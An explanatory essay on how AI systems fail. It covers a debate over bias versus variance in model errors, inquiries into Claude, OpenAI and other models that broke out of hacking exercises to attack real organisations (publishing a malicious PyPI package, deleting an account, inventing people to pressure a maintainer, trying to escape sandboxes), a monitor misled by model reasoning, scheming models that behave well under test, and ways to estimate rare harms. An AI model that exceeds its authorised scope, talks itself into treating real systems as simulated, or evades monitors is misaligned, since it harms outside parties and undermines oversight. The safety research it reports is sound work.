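Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as systematic errors become more common. In the experiments, bias and variance both increased on questions that took longer reasoning, but variance increased faster. Suppose bias and variance each contribute 0.01 to the error on short tasks, while on long tasks bias contributes 0.02 and variance 0.08. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the error from bias has doubled.

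RobertM imagines a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but RobertM thinks it could still coherently pursue goals that conflict with ours. Sohl-Dickstein replies that we would still be in a much better position, because any unintended goal the model pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time.

This answer partly addresses the fear that many copies will work together towards one bad end, but it is much less reassuring about rare situations. A system that always does harm in a one-in-a-million situation, and never elsewhere, has a bias² of 0.000001 averaged over all runs, even though all its harmful acts have the same cause. Random mistakes elsewhere could easily make those acts look like a negligible share of its errors.

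RobertM also complains that the paper "basically assumes away" models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because such a model would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is true if the measurement includes times when the model acts on its goal. But a scheming model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would add no bias to the results, which would show only its honest mistakes.

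The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them replied that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the conference record says that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The revised paper says this only of the models' failures and uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team rewrote them.

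### From current models to later ones

RobertM argues that the paper's abstract is misleading about how incoherence changes as models grow. In most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence, but those two are the experiment with small networks and a survey. In the survey, eleven people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, institutions and AI models. Some people ranked them by intelligence and the others by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. This is evidence about how people use the two words, and only weak evidence about how AI systems will fail. Only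 the third setting measures real language models, and its results are mixed.

Sohl-Dickstein also makes a weaker claim, which still stands: larger models are not *consistently* more coherent in their errors. Rabanser and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. For one measure, they ran each task several times and scored the agent's consistency as (2q − 1)², where q is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They considered consistency one of the two areas most in need of research. However, they didn't separate bias from variance in the agents' failures, so their results don't show which was growing as a share of the error.

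Extrapolating much further is a matter of judgement. Sohl-Dickstein points out that trends in training error have often held from toy systems up to very capable ones, and he expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But developers work directly to reduce training error, and no similar record exists for how errors divide between bias and variance. The researchers also did this work in the summer of 2025, with models far behind the best ones now in use.

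### Catastrophe without a consistent goal

If the industrial accident prediction is right, it supports the outcome-first view more than it offers reassurance. Harm that requires many copies of a model to pursue the same bad goal for a long time would become less likely, but harm from a single irreversible action would not, since one random failure can cause it. In the nuclear plant example, the plant melts down even though the AI has no hostile goal.

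A high share of variance also doesn't mean that the danger is small. If a system does harm once in a million runs purely through rare random draws, 99.9999% of its error is variance. If another does harm just as often, but always in the same rare situation, none of its error is variance when each situation is measured separately. Incoherence, the share of error that is variance, would help someone find out why each system did harm, but they couldn't use it to predict how many harmful acts to expect.

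The experiments also couldn't have detected harm this rare. Thirty attempts have about a 0.003% chance of including an event with a probability of one in a million. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough to estimate the average bias and variance over a whole benchmark, but further samples on individual questions kept producing rare answers. The measure also gives every failed software test within a problem the same weight, so an agent that occasionally breaks a date display would score the same as one that occasionally erases the backups.

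## What did the inquiry into Claude's attacks on real systems find?

Thirty attempts at a benchmark question are too few to reveal what an agent does once in tens of thousands of runs. Another approach is to find a run in which something went badly wrong and rerun the model from just before it happened. The most detailed public study of this kind concerns Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises.

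### Four incidents in seven runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

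All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

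In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag inside the exercise and instead attacked a real company it came across online, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, to get the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

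The last of the six runs involved an unreleased research model. The exercise automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, so the model searched for another target and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It eventually gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information there. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the builder of this exercise too.

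Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which make up seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The two totals cover different kinds of transcripts, so the gap doesn't show that the behaviour is almost 3,000 times rarer than it first looked. The first total covers cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The second also includes training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Only about 2% of the transcripts in the second total showed any sign of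 internet access, so most of them provide little evidence of what Claude does when it can reach outsiders.

Neither total measures how often a model attacks outsiders when it is stuck on an exercise and can reach the internet. To measure that, we would need to count the runs in which both were true. If there were only 20 such runs, for example, seven attacks would be a rate of 35%.

### A change of diagnosis

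In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the systems they attacked as part of it. Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop by itself after realising its target was real.

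By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

The new diagnosis is biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done.

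Mythos 5's run shows why Anthropic reconsidered. Early on, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's systems and not acceptable. But in the same passage of reasoning it concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It then spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions trying to publish the package, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed for registration. A human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

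### Rerunning the transcripts

A model's explanation of its own actions may be wrong, so Anthropic relied partly on resampling the models from chosen points in their transcripts. Researchers can edit a transcript first, for instance by adding evidence that a website is real, and see whether the model acts differently. To follow the model for several steps, they have another Claude model simulate replies from outside systems, so no real people are affected. A language model then sorts the results.

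The simplest test is to rerun each model from just before its decisive step, with nothing changed. Mythos 5 took the step again in about 77% of reruns, Opus 4.7 in about 83%, and the research model in nearly all of them. If these actions had been unlikely from that point, almost none of the reruns would have repeated them.

The reruns start after each model had already taken many steps towards harmful action, and a model may continue in the direction its transcript suggests. A fresh run might never reach that point. But the four Opus 4.7 runs all began from the start of the exercise, and all four ended in an attack on the same company.

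Tests that put other models in the same position showed that behavior depends heavily on the exact situation. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead at Mythos 5's decision point, but it nearly always did at the research model's. Testing only the first would have made it look much safer than it was.

#### Evidence that the internet was real

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't address the question.

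This comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies were asked a direct question, and they hadn't read the false instruction about internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a reason to expect a simulation. But the instruction doesn't explain why the model became more confident that it was in a simulation as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Researchers paused the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

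Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when researchers asked an ordinary question, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

The researchers then edited the evidence at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they strengthened the signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. This experiment used a different measure from the plain reruns.

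When a single sentence in the latest output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This fits recklessness better than intent to harm, since a model that wanted to harm outsiders would have had no reason to stop when it learned they were real.

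#### Reminders that wear off

Researchers also inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without this message, but it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read. That rate fell to 55% if it had taken one more turn since the message, and to 40% after three turns.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The experiment covered only three turns, so we don't know whether the effect of a reminder keeps fading or levels off. If it keeps fading, a rule at the start of a 30-hour run may have little influence by the end.

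#### Different causes behind similar attacks

Opus 4.7 didn't share Mythos 5's difficulty in telling whether its target was real. When asked whether the company it was attacking was a real business, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's systems, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When researchers asked who had given that authorisation, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

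Editing the transcript confirmed that the model's behaviour depended on authorisation. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns and in 67% when researchers added proof that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages. A direct prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

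A clear enough warning that the target was real would eventually have stopped Mythos 5 but would have had no effect on Opus 4.7. This difference is good evidence for the disposition-first view, because the two attacks look alike from outside but need different corrections.

The early Opus 4.6 model never described its surroundings as simulated, and in 87% of its recorded reasoning it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic worries less about this case because the model had tried so often to give up, but it hasn't studied the case as closely.

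#### Was the research model lucky?

When Anthropic reran the research model from the moment it had decided to stop, for up to ten actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The original decision to stop had been one of the more hopeful parts of the July report.

Claude never stopped its attack when researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, so recognising the company did affect whether it stopped. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Without that statement, it usually saw the real name and continued.

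How reassuring this is depends on whether the model's later decisions would be independent of its earlier ones. If it has a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about an 82% chance within 300. But if whatever made it continue the first time also makes it continue the next, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

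Giving the model a way to quit worked much better. When the instructions included a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. The lack of such a command was part of the situation that made the attack likely.

#### Looking inside the model and its training

The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those (19%) a tool produced a description suggesting the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

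Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in its training data, but it did find a decision that probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without this training, partly because its staff found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake.

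A later experiment supports that judgement by showing that training can strengthen or weaken the tendency towards biased reasoning, so it isn't just chance. Anthropic went back to a midpoint in the training of Mythos 5 and continued from there with a broader set of these tasks. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning in 12 test scenarios fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

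### The 150-run replication

Besides using resampling to examine a handful of transcripts in depth, Anthropic built simulated exercises to measure how often models would behave this way from a fresh start. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

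These figures are not reliable estimates of rates in real use. An AI auditor ran the exercises and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the numbers are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permissions. In all the runs with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. An agent that attacks people it has correctly concluded are simulated is much less worrying than one that attacks real people. But Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion about the real internet.

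### The UK's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident at about the same time, and the total number of runs is much clearer in this case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models.

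In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior.

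The nine runs weren't fully independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One copy's misconduct therefore made it easier for others to misbehave. This didn't happen in any of the four incidents Anthropic reported.

#### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the worst run. An agent can read only a limited amount at once, so on a long job it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They used a simulator in place of the internet.

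With about four of these details, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns.

This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one clear sentence ended the original plan. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, whereas these details were in a summary that was soon followed by more of the model's own actions. Reminders of scope also became less effective as the model took further actions.

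The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the maintainer was a bot, though many human developers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they saw supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated. Random mistakes would have pointed both ways, so in the hot mess research's terms these errors reflect bias rather than variance.

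Mythos 5 behaved worst, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. For some models, this gap between answers and actions was smaller when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

#### A hundred simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Four of the Claude models also appear in Anthropic's replication, and the results are strikingly different:

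| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic's exercises | Attempt to deliver malicious code, AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

AISI's figures cover only the final stage of an attack, while Anthropic's include lesser steps such as faking an identity, so their rates should differ somewhat. Still, the rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about a hundred. Both tests found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the other models, and that comparison is much more trustworthy than any single percentage.

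Two of the other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller or if it were better at getting past them. Someone who counted only outcomes would rate the two models as equally safe.

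The newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

### Rare overall, likely in its situation

An average rate across all runs hides how often a model attacks in the situations that lead to attacks. If one run in 100,000 involves a stuck agent with open internet access and unclear permissions, and the model attacks an outsider in 21% of those runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, its overall attack rate is about 1 in 480,000.

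OpenAI models have made the same error as Opus 4.7. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in another Irregular test, which also had internet access by mistake, OpenAI models broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name.

The evidence is fairly strong that the attacks reflected a tendency rather than an accident. They mostly recurred in reruns, several separate runs produced them without any resampling, and the rate differed greatly between models in the same scenarios. Some things that mattered to the people affected still depended on chance, such as whether the research model stopped when it did.

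Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the models, though. AISI, a separate organisation, reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from a different incident, but the two teams discussed their findings as they worked. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing transcripts of its own incident with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings from either inquiry by early December 2026.

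In October, METR published a review that is easy to confuse with the inquiry's findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an Anthropic document from August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication.

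### What isolation would have prevented

Someone with the outcome-first view could accept all of these findings and still say that they weren't needed to prevent the harm. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cutting the connection would have worked equally well whether the cause was biased reasoning, an honest mistake or a stray token. After its own incident, AISI (2026) likewise wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

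The protections that worked also didn't depend on understanding the model. The maintainer rejected bad code, and PyPI's security systems removed a malicious package. However, AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions without the model's written reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's researchers had made much the same mistake in July.

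But the protection was missing partly because of beliefs about the models' dispositions. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

Isolation also has to withstand the model's own attempts to escape. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an environment that was supposed to contain them. Anthropic tested for similar behavior by giving models simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The same sandbox would therefore face far more escape attempts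 from some models than from others.

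## Can testing establish how rare a harmful action is, or its cause?

A few dozen runs can show that a model often tries to escape its sandbox, as Mythos 5 did in 59% of runs, but the rates that matter most in high-stakes settings are far lower. Suppose a company wants evidence that its agent will take some irreversible action in at most one run in a billion. The obvious approach is to run the agent many times and count how often it takes that action.

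### How many clean trials a low rate needs

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful action in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three thousand trials without a harmful action support a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in a billion takes about three billion such trials. If each trial lasts ten minutes, that is 57,000 years of running time, or nearly six years for 10,000 copies of the model running continuously.

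A model that only just meets the standard will probably fail this test. If its true rate is exactly 1 in a billion, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three billion trials without a harmful action. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28 billion. If developers retrain the model after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the new version may have new faults.

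The 3/n bound assumes that the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use, and that someone notices every harmful action. If an automated judge detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the judge never detects one kind of harm, running more trials will not reveal it.

### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and had to meet the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't show that software meets such a limit.

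Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

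Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend of improvement could replace further testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers worked through six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program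 and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can refute independence in unreliable systems but can't establish it in extremely reliable ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead us to believe. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

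t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the test is the only evidence of a system's reliability, a system that has run without failure has even odds of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will last another million hours is about 0.1%. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs a median time to failure of a million hours must have good reason, before testing starts, to expect the system to meet that target.

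Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found only modest support. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but that claim still falls several orders of magnitude short.

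*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returns to the subject and argues that the basic message still holds, although faster computers have made much longer tests feasible. It identifies a new weak point, which is whether the test equipment and whatever judges the results can be trusted. It also rejects the common reading that the earlier work set one numerical limit for all software. The lowest failure rate anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

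AI developers face much the same problem. They can run millions of tests, but they often rely on simulated tools and on other models as judges. Their systems are also far more complex than the flight software that worried engineers in 1993.

### Estimating an event without waiting for it

Importance sampling makes a rare event common on purpose and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this unsafe version and give each harmful one the weight

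P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the original model's rate. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, and their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

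That greatly reduces the testing needed, but 1 in 10,000 is still 100,000 times more common than 1 in a billion. The method also works well only if the unsafe version does harm in the same ways as the original would, and someone has to supply the situations to test it in.

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. It proposes adding a catastrophe detector to the end of the model, which is a second network that classifies actions as catastrophic or not. Researchers then represent the likely inputs as a probability distribution and work out how each layer of the combined network transforms it. In the simplest version, they approximate the activity at each layer with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability that the detector is triggered.

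If this worked, it could expose a schemer that testers never catch misbehaving. The schemer would still have a small chance of mistaking real use for a test, or a test for real use, so its probability of causing a catastrophe would be higher than a harmless model's. The estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate to reveal the difference.

The proposal depends on several things nobody has yet achieved. The Center doesn't know how to build a suitable detector, and the approximations also have to be accurate for extremely unusual activity, where there is almost no data to check them against.

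Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token highest after a random input. They chose tokens that ranked highest between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

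One method split the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumed that the two parts varied independently. The method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did better still.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a chance of 1 in a billion is nine successive chances of 1 in 10. It was often more accurate than recombination. But when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could score better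 because its errors tended to be overestimates.

This is progress on a hard problem, but the models were tiny and the event was the production of a single token. Nobody has shown that such methods can estimate how often a frontier agent will erase a company's backups.

Jones and colleagues use a simpler method, extrapolation. They fit a trend to the ten test queries most likely to produce a harmful output and extend it to a much larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assumed that the larger set would contain the same mix of queries.

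### Simulating a deployment

Another approach is to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has a new model write a replacement. An automated judge then counts the bad responses to produce a forecast, which OpenAI can check against real traffic after the release.

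The company tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and used it to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast at 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Their deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen to be difficult. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would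 stay the same as the previous model's. They were better mainly where rates had changed a lot.

Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can probably reduce.

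OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that threshold is 5,000 times more common than behaviour that occurs once in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that won't help with dangers that arise only when a new model gets new tools.

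Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model invent the tools' responses, starting from 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judge model mistook simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

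### Reliability and average accuracy

More modest amounts of testing can still show how a system's failures are distributed. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates reliability from average accuracy. It divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. If an agent always fails at the same few tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails at different tasks on each run.

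In the group's tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, reliability again improved much less than accuracy. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. On open-ended tasks, the models got no better at telling their successes from their failures.

The models are now at least a year old, so the gap may have changed. The tests also provide very little evidence about rare harm, because the group ran each task only five times. An agent that succeeds in all five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45% on that task (the exact 95% upper bound, since the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few runs).

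### Is a disposition easier to establish?

A strong disposition is much easier to detect than a low rate, once testers know what triggers it. If an agent deletes data half the time when its login fails, testers who run it five times with a broken login have a 97% chance of seeing at least one deletion. This is why reruns of the Claude incidents were informative.

Ruling out a disposition is much harder. An agent that behaves well in 25 reruns of one situation may still do harm in that situation up to 11% of the time. Reruns also can't cover situations nobody has thought of, so other kinds of evidence are needed, and each has its own problems.

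#### Stated reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal an intention that its action alone would not. Williams and colleagues say that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on reading this reasoning. But a model may leave out important steps, reason in ways that are harder to follow, or learn to hide its intentions. AISI reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

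Access to a model's reasoning matters more for detecting some behaviours than others. In OpenAI's study, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour on public chat data rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the judges could not see the models' reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judges can often spot a false claim to have searched the web from the rest of the transcript, but they would not see a plan to behave well until after release.

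#### Tests that models can recognise

Simulated tests let researchers create the rare situations that matter most, but models can often tell that the situations are artificial. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. It often recognized tests by their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py.

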